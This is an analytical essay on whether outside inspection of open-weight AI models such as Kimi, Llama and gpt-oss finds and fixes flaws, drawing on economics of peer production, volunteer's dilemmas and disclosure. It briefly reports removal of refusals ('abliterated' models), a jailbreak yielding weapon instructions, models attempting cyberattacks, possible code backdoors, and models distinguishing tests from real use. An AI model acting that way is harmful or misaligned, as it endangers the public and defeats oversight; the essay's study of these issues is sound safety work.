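# Outside Scrutiny of Open-Weight AI Models and the Incentives to Hide What It Finds

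## Open-weight models and what outsiders can check

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model whose trained parameters anyone can download. Examples include Meta's Llama, DeepSeek's R1 and Moonshot AI's Kimi. These are large language models, which produce text by repeatedly computing how likely each possible next fragment is. Supporters of open weights say they lower costs, strengthen competition and free customers from dependence on a few suppliers. They also argue that open weights improve safety, because if anyone can inspect a model, more people will look for its flaws and somebody will find and fix them sooner. This argument relies on outside scrutiny, meaning inspection by people whom the model's developer neither employs nor directs.

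### Weights, fine-tuning and degrees of openness

A model's parameters, or weights, are billions of numbers. During training, the developer runs huge quantities of text through the model and adjusts the numbers a little at a time to improve its predictions. The final values contain what the model has learned. Fine-tuning continues this adjustment on a much smaller set of examples. Developers use it to turn a raw text predictor into an assistant that answers some questions and refuses others. People who download the model can also fine-tune it, for example to adapt it to legal work or to train it to stop refusing.

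*How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) defines an open-weight model as one released with its complete weights, its tokenizer (which cuts text into fragments), a full account of its architecture, and enough code to run it on any input and read all the probabilities it computes. Users of a closed model can only send text through an interface and receive text back, and the hidden procedure in between may include filters or several models. Testers who have only the interface have black-box access, which *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes as typical of most current third-party evaluations. White-box access lets testers read and alter the model's internals.

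None of this obliges the developer to show how it made the model. A fully open model also comes with its training data and training code. People often call both kinds "open source", but Bengio and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, prefer "open-weight" for most public releases because the developers withhold the training code and datasets. Llama, for instance, has a restrictive licence and comes with code for running the model but not for training it.

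Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, checked the documentation of 41 model releases against 24 criteria about pretraining, the long first stage of training. The 27 open-weight releases met an average of 5.19 criteria, and the 14 fully open ones met an average of 16.07. Part of that gap is true by definition, as they point out, because the availability of data and code determines both how a release is grouped and some of its score. Of the 27 open-weight releases, 23 met the criterion on the size of the training data, five met the one on how the developer acquired the data, and none met the one on access to training code. None of the 41 releases, including the fully open ones, met the criterion on overlap between the training text and the tests used to grade the model, so an outsider who sees a good score often cannot tell whether the model was trained on the answers.

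Even when a developer publishes a model's weights, dataset and training recipe, nobody can verify that the data and recipe produced the weights unless the training used operations that others can reproduce exactly, according to *OPEN-1B* (2026).

### What a downloader can check: the example of Kimi

Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, released Kimi K2.5 in January 2026 and Kimi K3 in July. Outsiders have examined several versions of Kimi, and their work shows fairly well what people can check when they can download a model.

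Behaviour is the easiest thing to check. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), two government bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested how well K3 could attack software and networks. K3 scored 32% on a benchmark built from 41 vulnerabilities in Chrome's JavaScript engine, and it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in an attack on a simulated corporate network. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. The two bodies published these results on 23 July, while Moonshot was still preparing to release the weights, so this kind of test does not require downloading them.

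Downloadable weights also give outsiders control over the test conditions. *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) compared K3 on Moonshot's own service, with the company's filter on, with the official weights running on another firm's servers without such a filter. The comparison is useful but imperfect, because the model reasoned at length before answering only on Moonshot's service, so a difference in behaviour could come from either the filter or the reasoning.

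Researchers who have a model's weights can also examine its internal computations. As a model processes text, each layer computes a long row of intermediate numbers, called activations, which an ordinary chat interface doesn't expose. *Metacognitive Steering* (2026) studied these in Kimi 2.6, which has about a trillion parameters in 61 layers. For each pair of runs, the researchers gave the model the same scientific problem, changed only the instruction about how to think, and subtracted one run's activations from the other's at every layer. The difference shows where in the network the change of approach registers. The researchers were studying scientific judgment, not looking for flaws. Plenty of work on released models is similar, and it counts as safety scrutiny only where it bears on a flaw.

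Third, a downloader can test how the model responds to retraining. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, OpenAI's Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) did this by fine-tuning their company's open-weight model, gpt-oss, as an attacker might. Anyone with Kimi's weights and enough computing power can do the same. Many people already do something close to this. CBS News, in *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, found more than 8,000 entries on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, under the search term "abliterated", which means that somebody has removed the model's refusals. But running and fine-tuning the largest models takes expensive hardware and skilled staff, which keeps out some attackers and some inspectors.

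Other parts of an open-weight model can stay closed. The European Open Source AI Index's entry *Kimi K2.5* (2026) lists a technical paper and downloadable weights for the finished model, but no weights for the base model from which Moonshot made it, and an empty code repository. Moonshot released more for K3. It published the weights and a technical report under a custom licence, as TechInformed reported in *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. An inventory on Hugging Face titled *Kimi K3* also lists six repositories of engineering code, including the sandbox software in which Moonshot trained the model to carry out tasks on a computer. But the sandbox software doesn't show which tasks Moonshot set there or what it rewarded, which an inspector would need to know to trace bad behaviour to its origin.

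The training data matters most for hidden behaviour, but developers tend to describe it in a sentence or two. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), for example, mentions trillions of tokens (text fragments) with a focus on science, coding and general knowledge, from which OpenAI had filtered some harmful material. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, argues that as long as the training data for the Chinese model family Qwen is closed, nobody can conclusively rule out that a Qwen model would insert a backdoor, a concealed way in for an attacker, into the code it writes.

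The developer's own test results also do not come with the weights. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, give the example of Meta, which released its most advanced models of the time as open weights and published no assessment of them against its own safety framework. Outsiders can repeat some such tests, but they cannot learn which ones gave the company results it did not like.

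### The claim, in its advocates' words

The most prominent recent statement of the claim is Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter of 24 July. The signatories write that open weights let "a broad community of researchers and developers" study how a model behaves, find its weak points, build protections and keep improving it. They add that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect. They give no example of a model flaw that anyone found and fixed this way. They argue by analogy with open-source software, which they say showed that transparency can be more secure than obscurity, and conclude only that AI safety "may depend on" giving more people the ability to test models.

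Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, says 235 companies signed the letter and reads it as an attempt to prevent American restrictions on open weights. Many of the signatories sell chips, hosting or software that open models create demand for. That does not make them wrong, but their number measures support for the letter and is little evidence of how often scrutiny works. Anthropic, which sells access to closed models and has the opposite interest, did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, disputed that open weights make safeguards easier to develop and, as CBS News reported, thought the opposite "at least as likely".

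A more detailed version of the letter's claim comes from China, in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), which Tse, Galeev and colleagues wrote for Concordia AI, a social enterprise concerned with AI safety, and Z.ai, the developer of the open-weight GLM models. They expect outside researchers to find bugs, biases and discrepancies between what a developer claims and what its model does. They also expect open release to widen the pool of evaluators to civil society, regulators and the firms that build on a model. Citing other scholarship, they say that security flaws surface sooner in open systems and that developers patch them sooner. Unlike the letter, they add that the benefit "is not automatic" and depends on whether the people around a model have the skills and coordination to act on findings. This condition makes their statement more useful than the letter's, because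 evidence could show that it is unmet.

### Released copies and optional fixes

The main doubt concerns what happens after somebody finds a flaw. A developer can release a closed model's weights at any time but cannot recall them afterwards, because others have copied the files and may pass them on indefinitely. Nobody in the debate seems to dispute this. Microsoft and its co-signatories concede that released weights are beyond the developer's control and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls the spread of risk after release irreversible and the safeguards relatively easy to remove. Z.ai acted on the same concern when it released GLM-5.3. As Tse and colleagues recount, vetted security partners tested the model first, wider access followed, and the company published the full weights only after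 finishing its safety evaluations.

Because released weights cannot be recalled, flaws in open-weight models are also harder to fix. When the operator of a closed model corrects it, every user gets the corrected version at once, but the developer of an open-weight model can only publish a new version. Tse and colleagues observe that an update works only where downstream developers (those who build products or modified models on the released weights) choose to adopt it, and by then a flaw in a popular base model may be in many products. Meanwhile, publicly reporting the flaw can help attackers exploit every copy that has not been updated.

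A clean report on an open-weight model does not carry over to the thousands of models fine-tuned from it. Fine-tuning even on harmless data can weaken a model's safety training, and Özcan and colleagues warn that standard tests often miss the damage. The developer also cannot see how people use their copies, so it misses signs of misuse that the operator of a closed model can watch for, and outsiders have to make up for some of that loss.

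An advantage of open weights is that a downstream developer who learns of a flaw can fix it without waiting for the original developer. They can retrain the model or put a filter in front of it, though how often developers do this is an empirical question.

### Four steps, and how each can fail

The safety claim depends on four steps: someone looks for a flaw, finds it, and tells others, and the flaw is then dealt with. Moderate losses at each step add up quickly. For illustration, if each step succeeded 80% of the time once the previous one had, only about 41% of flaws would be dealt with (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8).

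The first step fails if no competent outsider examines a widely used model for flaws, or if outsiders all examine the same few models or the same few kinds of flaw. Download counts don't show whether anyone has examined a model, and a few well-inspected models can't represent the rest. AISI chose GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro for its cyber tests because each might be the leading open-weight model in that field. This is a sensible use of public money, but it leaves out most releases.

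The second step fails when someone inspects the model and misses a flaw. Tests that only examine a model's answers to text prompts set a lower bound on how badly it can behave, as Tse and colleagues note, and some models now distinguish a test from real use. A false alarm is also a failure, because it wastes others' time and makes the next report easier to ignore.

A safety finding is evidence that a model has a harmful flaw, a hidden behaviour or a dangerous capability, or that it lacks a safety property its developer claims. The third step fails when the person who makes such a finding tells no one, or tells only their employer or paying clients. A private report to the developer is often the responsible way to begin, but the step still fails if the developer does nothing and the people who run copies of the model never hear of the finding.

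The last step is the hardest to judge. A correction in the developer's next model helps future users but does not fix copies already in use. The flaw is fully dealt with only when those who run the affected copies have updated them, added a working protection or stopped using them. The clearest failure is when the developer does not respond at all. Mindgard, a security company, told CBS News that it had got Kimi 2.6 to produce instructions for making bombs and chemical weapons, alerted Moonshot and heard nothing back.

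### Who inspects, who pays, and what would last

Seven kinds of inspector do this work, and their money comes from different places:

- Academics: universities and public research councils pay them.
- Hobbyists: nobody pays them, and they supply their own time and computing.
- Nonprofits: foundations and private donors pay for most of their work.
- Security vendors: their customers pay, and a published finding also advertises the firm.
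- Rival developers: they pay out of their own revenue and investors' money.
- Downstream developers: they pay from the budget of the product they are building.
- Governments: taxpayers pay, through bodies such as AISI and CAISI.

Inspection of released models is self-sustaining if it keeps pace with new releases without depending on one sponsor or on the developers being inspected. Keeping pace is hard because knowledge of one model quickly becomes outdated. For example, Kimi K3 followed K2.5 by about six months. Documentation also does not reliably improve from one release to the next. Islam and Zaman compared 24 pairs of successive releases and found that disclosure fell in 11 pairs and rose in only six.

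The test of independence is how much scrutiny would remain if the largest funder left, or if developers stopped giving outsiders grants, free computing and early access. If new models would then go unexamined, the scrutiny is real but depends on that support. Outsiders will always depend on developers to publish the weights. A developer cannot take released weights back from an inspector whose findings it dislikes, but it can withhold the weights of its next model.

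## Theory: why anyone would inspect a model without being paid

For scrutiny to outlast any one sponsor, some people must inspect models without a fee or a grant. Simple economics gives little reason to expect them to, because the inspector does all the work and everyone who uses the model shares the benefit. But the same reasoning would have ruled out Linux, an operating system that thousands of volunteers helped write. Theorists who tried to explain Linux worked out the conditions under which unpaid collaboration tends to succeed. Inspecting a model by typing requests into it meets those conditions fairly well, but most other inspection work meets them poorly.

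### Benkler's three conditions

The economist Ronald Coase argued in the 1930s that people organise production either through markets, guided by prices, or through firms, guided by managers, depending on which costs less. Benkler (2002), in *Coase's Penguin, or, Linux and The Nature of the Firm*, observed that most people who wrote free software were guided by neither. Many contributors chose their own tasks on a shared resource, a method he called commons-based peer production. Its advantage is that people often know better than a manager what they are good at and what they feel like doing. But they also misjudge themselves, so such projects need a way to filter out poor work.

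Benkler set three conditions for peer production to thrive. The work must be modular, so that people can do parts of it independently and at different times. Most of the parts must be small enough for somebody with a spare hour and a mild interest to finish one, though it helps to have larger parts for more committed people. Rejecting bad contributions and combining the good ones must take little effort. If all three conditions hold, the size of the job hardly matters. A project that needs thousands of hours is within reach if fifteen thousand people take part, because each gives very little.

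NASA's Clickworkers project met all three conditions. Volunteers spent about five minutes at a time marking craters on small pieces of a map of Mars, and software averaged many people's marks so that individual mistakes cancelled out. Volunteer textbooks did much worse. *The Economics of Social Production*, a chapter of Benkler's *The Wealth of Networks* (2006), describes a South African project whose books had to comply with state guidelines. The chapters therefore had to fit together closely, each contributor had to take on a large piece, and many volunteers never finished theirs.

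The chapter adds the precondition that ordinary people already own the equipment. Volunteers could write software and encyclopaedia articles because a home computer was enough.

Benkler did not worry much about free riding, which means benefiting from a shared good while leaving others to produce it. Copying software takes nothing away from the people who wrote it. A project only needs enough contributors, so it can do well with a million idle users if a few thousand other people do the work.

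### How far inspection fits

Prompting a model to see how it answers is the part of inspection most like marking craters. Each attempt takes a few minutes and doesn't depend on anyone else's. A casual user can try a single request, and a committed one can write a program that sends thousands. The main difference is that nobody can list every possible request to a language model, whereas NASA could list every piece of the map and hand out the ones nobody had covered. Volunteers will therefore try popular ideas repeatedly and leave other areas untouched.

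The work of interpreting a large model's internals is hard to divide. Each layer works on the output of the layers before it, so someone who studies one layer alone cannot tell what the rest of the network does with the result. The study of Kimi 2.6, for example, needed activations from every layer. Even a small contribution therefore requires running the whole model, and few individuals can afford to run the largest ones. If a team paid to run the model and published the recorded activations, volunteers could label them piece by piece, much as volunteers marked craters on a website that NASA scientists built.

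Combining the results takes a lot of work for both kinds of inspection. A model may give a harmful answer once and refuse the next ten times, so whoever checks a report must run the same request repeatedly on the same version and settings. The checker must then decide whether the answer is harmful and whether the flaw is new. Suppose volunteers send in 1,000 reports, of which 50 are genuine and new, and each report takes half an hour to check. The checkers then spend 500 hours, or ten hours for every new flaw. Averaging does not help much, because a rare flaw that only one person has triggered looks just like a mistake.

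Repairs are harder to combine than reports. In a free software project, as Benkler describes it, one person spots a bug, someone proposes a fix, others review it, and a maintainer adds it to the program. Reviewers can read the changed lines. A model's weights contain no faulty line to correct, and retraining the model to remove one flaw may change its behaviour elsewhere, so reviewers have to test the whole model again.

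The developer is the obvious party to collect the reports and publish an improved model, but it is usually a company, and that may put volunteers off. Benkler thought that people would sooner give their time to NASA than to "a debugging site set up by Microsoft", and he suggested that AOL's volunteer moderators left when they realised how much their work added to the company's value. But free software, his own main example, kept attracting contributors while a few people made billions from it. He left the strength of this effect to empirical research.

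Studies of open models suggest that the people around them behave more like users than like a workforce. Linåker, Osborne and colleagues (2025) interviewed 17 developers from 14 open language model projects for *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI*. They found that who can contribute depends on how far the work can be divided, how much expertise it takes, and who controls access. They also review earlier research on Hugging Face, which found that people engage intensely with a model at its release and soon move to a newer one. Work on models there mostly aims to improve performance, whereas maintaining ordinary software includes a good deal of bug fixing. The Hugging Face research covers only activity on that site and would miss an inspection published as a paper. Still, people who move on within weeks are poorly suited to checking reports and following up repairs.

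### Motives for finding fault

Lerner and Tirole (2002), in *Some Simple Economics of Open Source*, argued that a programmer joins a project when the benefits, now and later, outweigh the time it takes from other work. The immediate benefits are a program that solves the programmer's own problem and the pleasure of the work. Eric Allman, for example, wrote the forerunner of the mail program Sendmail because Berkeley's computer networks could not exchange messages properly. The later benefits are job offers, access to investors and the respect of peers. Lerner and Tirole group these as signalling, because all depend on showing talent to an audience.

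Of the motives for unpaid work, own use carries over best to finding flaws in somebody else's model. A downstream developer loses customers if its product misbehaves, so it has a reason to test the model it builds on. But it will look only for flaws that affect its product. A company that uses a model to sort invoices gains nothing by testing whether the model would help someone make a pathogen. A developer that finds a flaw can also fix its own copy, and own use then gives it no reason to tell anyone else.

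Enjoyment remains a motive for some of the work. Some people like the puzzle of getting a model to break its own rules, but repeating another person's reported test forty times to see how often the result holds is a chore.

Signalling is less dependable. Lerner and Tirole expect it to be strong when the right people see the work, when effort makes a real difference to the result, and when the result is good evidence of talent. A striking failure in a famous model gets attention, but finding it with a lucky prompt is weak evidence of talent. Tracing the failure to its cause inside the network is much stronger evidence, but it is also the work volunteers are least likely to have the resources for. When careful testing finds nothing wrong, outsiders can hardly tell a skilled inspector from a lazy one, although a reliable clean result is useful to everyone who runs the model. A finding could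 help or hurt the inspector's career, because it may lead a security firm to hire them but make the model's developer less willing to.

Signalling also pulls people towards the same targets. Lerner and Tirole point out that programmers want to work where they have an audience, which is where other programmers already are. A project may therefore flourish or fail mainly because people expect it to. Lerner and Tirole see the same pattern in academic research, where some fields are neglected for years while others of no greater merit are crowded. This implies that people will inspect a few well-known released models many times and most others not at all, even if they do a lot of work in total.

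Dull but necessary jobs are the most likely to be neglected when nobody is paid to do them. Supporters of the programming language Perl set up an institute partly to make sure the documentation got written. The institute failed, though Lerner and Tirole acknowledge that personalities may have been to blame. Checking reports and testing obscure models are similarly dull and necessary.

Paying volunteers may not solve this. Benkler cites experiments and surveys in which people did less of an activity they had been doing for free once they were paid for it, because payment weakened their other reasons for doing it. Small payments are the riskiest, since they attract few new people and may drive away existing ones. A developer that offers a token reward for each flaw could receive fewer reports than if it had offered only thanks. A full salary would avoid this problem but would require a sponsor.

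### The volunteer's dilemma

Suppose inspection has no side benefits such as pleasure or fame, and users care only about whether somebody checks the model. *Volunteer's Dilemma* (Diekmann, 1985) analyses a game with this structure. A model has N users, and each decides whether to inspect it without knowing what the others will do. Each inspector loses c. If at least one user inspects, all N users gain b, which is greater than c. If nobody inspects, nobody gains anything. A user does better by inspecting only if nobody else does, so neither choice is always best.

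If the users are identical and cannot coordinate, the game has one equilibrium in which they all behave alike, and in it each of them inspects with some probability. Let q be the probability that a given user does not inspect. The rest follows in four steps:

1. A user who inspects ends up with b − c for certain.
2. A user who does not inspect gets b unless all the other N − 1 users also stay idle, so the expected gain is b(1 − q^(N−1)).
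3. Users will leave the choice to chance only if both options are equally good. Setting b − c = b(1 − q^(N−1)) gives q^(N−1) = c/b, and so q = (c/b)^(1/(N−1)).
4. Nobody inspects if all N users stay idle, which happens with probability q^N = (c/b)^(N/(N−1)).

If inspection costs a fifth of what it is worth to each user (c/b = 0.2), the results are:

| Users (N) | Chance that a given user inspects | Expected number of inspectors | Chance that nobody inspects |
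|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80% | 1.60 | 4% |
| 10 | 16% | 1.64 | 17% |
| 100 | 1.6% | 1.61 | 19.7% |
| 10,000 | 0.016% | 1.61 | just under 20% |

As the number of users grows, each becomes less likely to inspect the model, and the expected number of inspectors stays at about 1.6. The chance that nobody inspects it rises from 4% towards 20%. Diekmann linked this to what psychologists call diffusion of responsibility, in which witnesses to an emergency are less likely to help if others could.

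The users also do poorly in this equilibrium. Each gets b − c, or 0.8b, on average, the same as if they always did the inspection themselves. If ten users hired one inspector and split the cost, each would get 0.98b.

These numbers are evidence against the idea that more users always mean more scrutiny, but they don't imply general neglect. The chance that nobody inspects never exceeds c/b, so if the burden of inspecting is small compared with the benefit to each user, somebody will probably inspect, however many users there are. But if c/b is 0.9, the chance that nobody inspects is 81% with two users and 89% with ten.

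If c is greater than b, no user will inspect for this reason alone, however much the inspection is worth to all of them together. For example, a thorough inspection might cost $50,000 and be worth $1,000 to each of 10,000 users. It would be worth $10 million in total, but no single user would pay $50,000 for a $1,000 benefit. Examining a large model's internals seems likely to cost most users more than it is worth to them, while trying out a few prompts does not.

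A larger b makes inspection more likely. *Cooperation as a volunteer's dilemma and the strategy of conflict* likewise finds that raising the damage from failure makes it more likely that someone volunteers. But b includes only damage to the people who might inspect. Some of the most serious dangers of open weights come from flaws that mainly help criminals attack strangers. These flaws don't harm the model's ordinary users, who therefore have no reason of this kind to look for them.

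The game assumes that one inspection always finds the flaw, that everyone hears about it without effort or expense, and that everyone then benefits. It therefore examines only whether someone looks, and assumes that the other three steps succeed. It also assumes that everyone decides at once. Real users can wait and inspect the model if nobody else publishes a report, although silence may mean either that nobody looked or that somebody looked and found nothing. In laboratory experiments, people volunteer more often than the equilibrium predicts, and the results do not support its prediction that larger groups fail more often. The percentages are therefore a guide to the incentives and should not be read as forecasts.

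### When users differ

The most important assumption is that all users are alike. Without it, the equilibrium in which each user decides at random whether to inspect becomes rather strange. Suppose one user has a cost-benefit ratio of 0.1 and another has a ratio of 0.5. Each must inspect with the probability that makes the other indifferent between inspecting and not inspecting, so the user with the lower ratio, who has more to gain relative to the effort, inspects half the time, while the other inspects 90% of the time. People are unlikely to behave like this. More plausibly, the user with more to gain inspects and the other relies on that work, which is also an equilibrium.

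Differences in motive change the result even more. Someone for whom the pleasure or reputation outweighs the effort of inspecting a model will inspect it whatever the others do. When some users have such motives, a bigger crowd makes inspection much more likely. If one user in a thousand has them, a model with 100 users has about a 10% chance of having at least one such person, and a model with 10,000 users is almost certain to have several.

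Benkler and Diekmann disagree mostly because they make different assumptions about the crowd. Benkler assumes that people have all sorts of motives, so a larger crowd includes more enthusiasts. In Diekmann's model everyone is identical, and each person has more reason to wait for someone else to act as the crowd grows. Real crowds are varied, and *Let George Do It*, which discusses Diekmann's game, says that large groups that overcame free riding are not hard to find.

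How much the variety helps depends on how rare suitable volunteers are. Perhaps one user in a thousand, or even more, may be suited to testing a model by prompting it. Interpreting a very large model takes motive, training and hardware. If only one user in a million has all three, a model with 10,000 users has about a 1% chance of attracting one.

Cheng (2005), in *Redundancy and Reliability*, argued that assigning more people to the same critical task can make a system less reliable, because each relies on the others. For example, a downstream developer may skip a test because it assumes the original developer or a government institute has already run it, and they may assume the same about the downstream developer.

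### Finding flaws and fixing them

Inspection is usually a matter of how much effort people make, and not simply of whether they do it. Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, studied how the efforts of several people combine to keep a system working, using three cases that he took from the economist Jack Hirshleifer. He illustrates them with the defence of a city:

- Total effort: the city has one wall, and its strength depends on the sum of everyone's work.
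- Weakest link: the wall is only as good as its lowest point, so the smallest effort decides the outcome.
- Best shot: there are several walls and only the highest one matters, so the largest effort decides.

In Varian's model, each person values a working system at v and bears a cost of c per unit of effort. The system works with probability P. In the "total effort" case, P depends on everyone's combined effort, and each additional unit raises it by less than the last. Each person wants more work done until v × P′ = c, where P′ is the gain in probability from one more unit. The person with the highest ratio of benefit to cost wants the largest total and supplies all of it, while everybody else free rides. The ideal total for the group is higher because it counts everyone's benefit. If people are identical, adding more of them raises the ideal total but leaves the actual total unchanged.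 The outcome is the same in the "best shot" case, where P depends only on the largest individual effort.

In the weakest-link case, by contrast, effort above the lowest level is wasted, so everyone does only as much as the least motivated person is willing to do.

Finding one particular flaw is close to a "best shot" problem, in which the result depends on the best individual effort. One skilled inspector who succeeds is enough, and many poor attempts add little. Covering the full range of a model's behaviour is closer to a "total effort" problem, in which the result depends on everyone's combined work. In both cases, most people can free ride without ruining the result, as long as somebody cares enough to inspect the model.

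Producing a corrected model is a best-shot problem, since one good correction can serve everyone. How much partial adoption helps depends on what the flaw does. If the flaw harms only the customers of whoever runs the model, every update protects some people. But if an attacker can exploit any copy that still has the flaw, the outcome depends on the weakest link. If 100 firms run the model and each independently has a 99% chance of updating, the chance that all of them update is only 37%. Updates help even less if the flaw is a dangerous capability, because the person who wants to misuse it also has a copy and will not install the correction.

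Having more users therefore helps with finding problems but hinders fixing them. Varian shows that if the work is easier for some people than for others, a total-effort system becomes more reliable as the group grows, because it is more likely to include someone who finds the work easy, while a weakest-link system becomes less reliable, because it is more likely to include someone who finds it hard. A very popular open-weight model thus has a good chance of attracting an enthusiastic inspector but little chance of having every copy repaired. People who compare open-weight models to open-source software usually focus on the first effect.

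The order in which people act also matters. If one person acts first and the other sees what they did, a total-effort system is no more reliable than if both had acted at the same time, and sometimes less, because the first can do nothing and leave the work to the second. A developer moves first when it releases a model, and it may test less if it expects outsiders to test more. Varian finds that this temptation is strongest when both sides have about equal stakes, and that a first mover with far more at stake may prefer to do all the work itself. Outside scrutiny could thus replace some of the developer's own testing, so counting outside reports would overstate the gain in safety.

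Varian also describes how the law could correct these incentives. Under total effort, it should make whoever can prevent failure most cheaply liable for everyone else's losses. For many model flaws that is probably the developer, which knows the training data and has its own earlier test results. In the weakest-link case, the law should set a standard of care for everyone and make those who fall short pay damages. For example, it could require firms to install safety corrections within a fixed time. Both measures require government action but don't rely on volunteers.

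### Ostrom's conditions, and who could enforce them

Communities have found another way to deal with free riding, which is to make rules for themselves. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied shared irrigation systems, fisheries, pastures and forests, some of which had lasted for centuries, and identified eight features that the durable ones tended to have. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, uses them to classify shared AI resources. He sorts these into five layers: data, computing, models, energy, and a layer of knowledge and evaluation that includes benchmarks. Setting Ostrom's features beside the usual way of releasing open weights shows how little of her structure is there:

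| Ostrom's feature | Inspection of a typical open-weight model |
|---|---|
| Clear limits on the resource and on who may use it | Anyone can download the model |
| Rules on use that suit local conditions and match what members contribute | Users owe no inspection in return |
| Those affected help to change the rules | The developer writes the licence |
| Monitors who answer to the users | Hosting sites can count downloads but cannot see private use |
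| Penalties that start small and increase | None for failing to contribute |
| Quick and cheap ways to settle disputes | The developer usually judges reports about its own model |
| Outside authorities let the users organise | Inspectors can form groups if they wish |
| Large systems organise in nested layers | Possible, for instance by industry or by model family |

Ostrom studied resources that people can use up, such as water and fish, but downloading a model doesn't use it up. Garrido-Merchán replies that the labour of maintaining a shared resource is limited even when copies are free. A benchmark that nobody maintains, for example, loses its value once its questions leak into training data. Benkler took from Ostrom a related distinction between sharing out a scarce resource and getting people to produce one. Information involves only the second problem, so Ostrom's rules about contributing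 matter far more for open weights than her rules about taking less.

Garrido-Merchán also distinguishes a governed commons from open access, where anyone may take and no community sets the rules. By his definition, a model that a company releases on its own terms is not a governed commons, however permissive the terms are. Being able to download a model does not oblige users to look after it or enable them to make others do so.

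A monitor would need to know who relies on a model and who has helped to inspect it. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face have some information about users, and published reports identify some of the inspectors. Penalizing a firm that contributes nothing is harder, because nobody can take the weights away from it. A hosting site could mark models that no outsider has examined, and large customers could refuse products built on them. Either measure would put some pressure on developers and sellers, but would hardly affect a company that runs its own copy privately.

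A smaller group, such as downstream developers that depend on the same model, could do better by forming a club that charges fees and hires inspectors. The club could give members the reports first and expel any firm that stopped paying. It would then have clear membership, contributions that match benefits, monitoring and a real penalty, which are most of the features Ostrom found in durable communities. It would also have a lasting reason to keep its findings from outsiders, including others running the same flawed model, because firms wouldn't need to join if they could read the reports for free.

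## Theory: when it pays to publish a finding or keep it quiet

Someone who has found a flaw must still decide whether to tell anyone. A club of downstream developers would have a reason to keep its findings to itself, and a developer that tests its own AI model before release may have one too. Economists have studied this decision since the early 1980s, mostly for sellers and company managers. They first found, surprisingly, that keeping quiet should hardly ever work.

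### Why silence should count against a seller

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagined a monopolist who sells boxes of apples. Buyers know that a box holds between zero and 100 apples and that the seller has counted them. The seller may stay silent but may not lie. If the label gives no number, buyers should conclude that the box is empty, because a seller with even three apples would earn more by writing "at least three". By the same logic, they should read "at least six" as exactly six. The seller foresees this and prints the true number. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, likewise found that buyers expect anything a salesman withholds to be unfavourable.

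Economists call this unravelling, because one group of sellers after another stops benefiting from silence. Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* illustrates it with students whose grade averages are spread evenly from 2.0 to 4.0. Suppose only students with at least 3.8 reveal their grades. The average of the silent students is then 2.9, so everyone between 2.9 and 3.8 does better by revealing theirs. Once they do, the silent average drops to 2.45, and another group has a reason to reveal. This continues until only the students at the very bottom have nothing to gain from revealing their grades.

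If AI developers were in the same position, customers would assume the worst about any model whose developer had published no safety results, so all but the worst developers would publish without outside inspectors having to make them.

The argument applies only to claims that a third party can check. Grossman contrasts a diamond's weight, which anyone can measure, with a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer specialist in the world. Releasing a model's weights helps make claims checkable, because anyone with the hardware can repeat a published test. But a claim that a model has no hidden behaviour is closer to the doctor's, because no set of tests can confirm it.

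Grossman proposed that sellers whose quality buyers cannot check offer a warranty against breakdown, since buyers can observe whether a product breaks down. A seller who offered less than a full warranty would reveal that its quality was low. This seems hard to apply to free weights, because a person who downloads them has paid nothing that the developer could refund, and the people harmed by a flaw may never have used the model.

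Customers must also think about what they have not been told. Suppose a model's safety is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1, and the developer always knows it. Half the customers reason as Grossman expects, and the other half assume that a silent developer's model is average, at 0.5. If developers below some cut-off t stay silent, the first group values their models at t/2, so silence is worth (0.5 + t/2)/2 on average. A developer at the cut-off gains equally from silence and publication, so t = (0.5 + t/2)/2, which gives t = 1/3. A third of developers can therefore hide their results, even though every customer could in principle work out what their silence implies.

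### When publishing costs something

In 1983 the accounting scholar Robert Verrecchia showed that unravelling also stops if disclosure is costly. As Zhu summarises the result in *Verrecchia (1983)*, a manager discloses only if quality is above a certain threshold. Buyers can no longer be sure that a silent seller has the worst possible product, because a fairly good one might not be worth the expense of announcing.

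Suppose publication costs c on the same 0-to-1 scale. A developer at the threshold T gets T − c by publishing. If it stays silent, customers value its model at T/2, the average value of models below the threshold. Setting these equal gives T = 2c, so 20% of developers stay silent when the cost is 0.1, and all of them do when it is 0.5 or more.

AI companies have several reasons not to publish safety research. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, studied 80 papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI and considered why other safety research might remain unpublished. Some of it also makes AI systems more capable, so publishing it could help competitors. Some could help people defeat safeguards. Writing a paper also takes work that a company may not want to do. These are reasons to expect companies to withhold some research, but finding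 out how often they do would require evidence from actual cases.

The risks of publishing differ by subject. Delaney and colleagues think publishing research on models' internal workings raises few problems, but that some work on resisting attacks is safer to keep private. Publishing a method for breaking safeguards is especially risky when the weights are public, because flawed copies stay in use. Keeping quiet about such a flaw may therefore be responsible, at least for a while, but customers cannot easily tell this from silence meant only to protect sales.

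The cost of disclosing a finding can also shrink as the finding ages. Zhu notes that this lowers the threshold for disclosure, which could explain why firms publish some news late. A developer might describe a weakness of an old AI model once it has moved its customers to a new one, though that would do little to help people still running the old weights.

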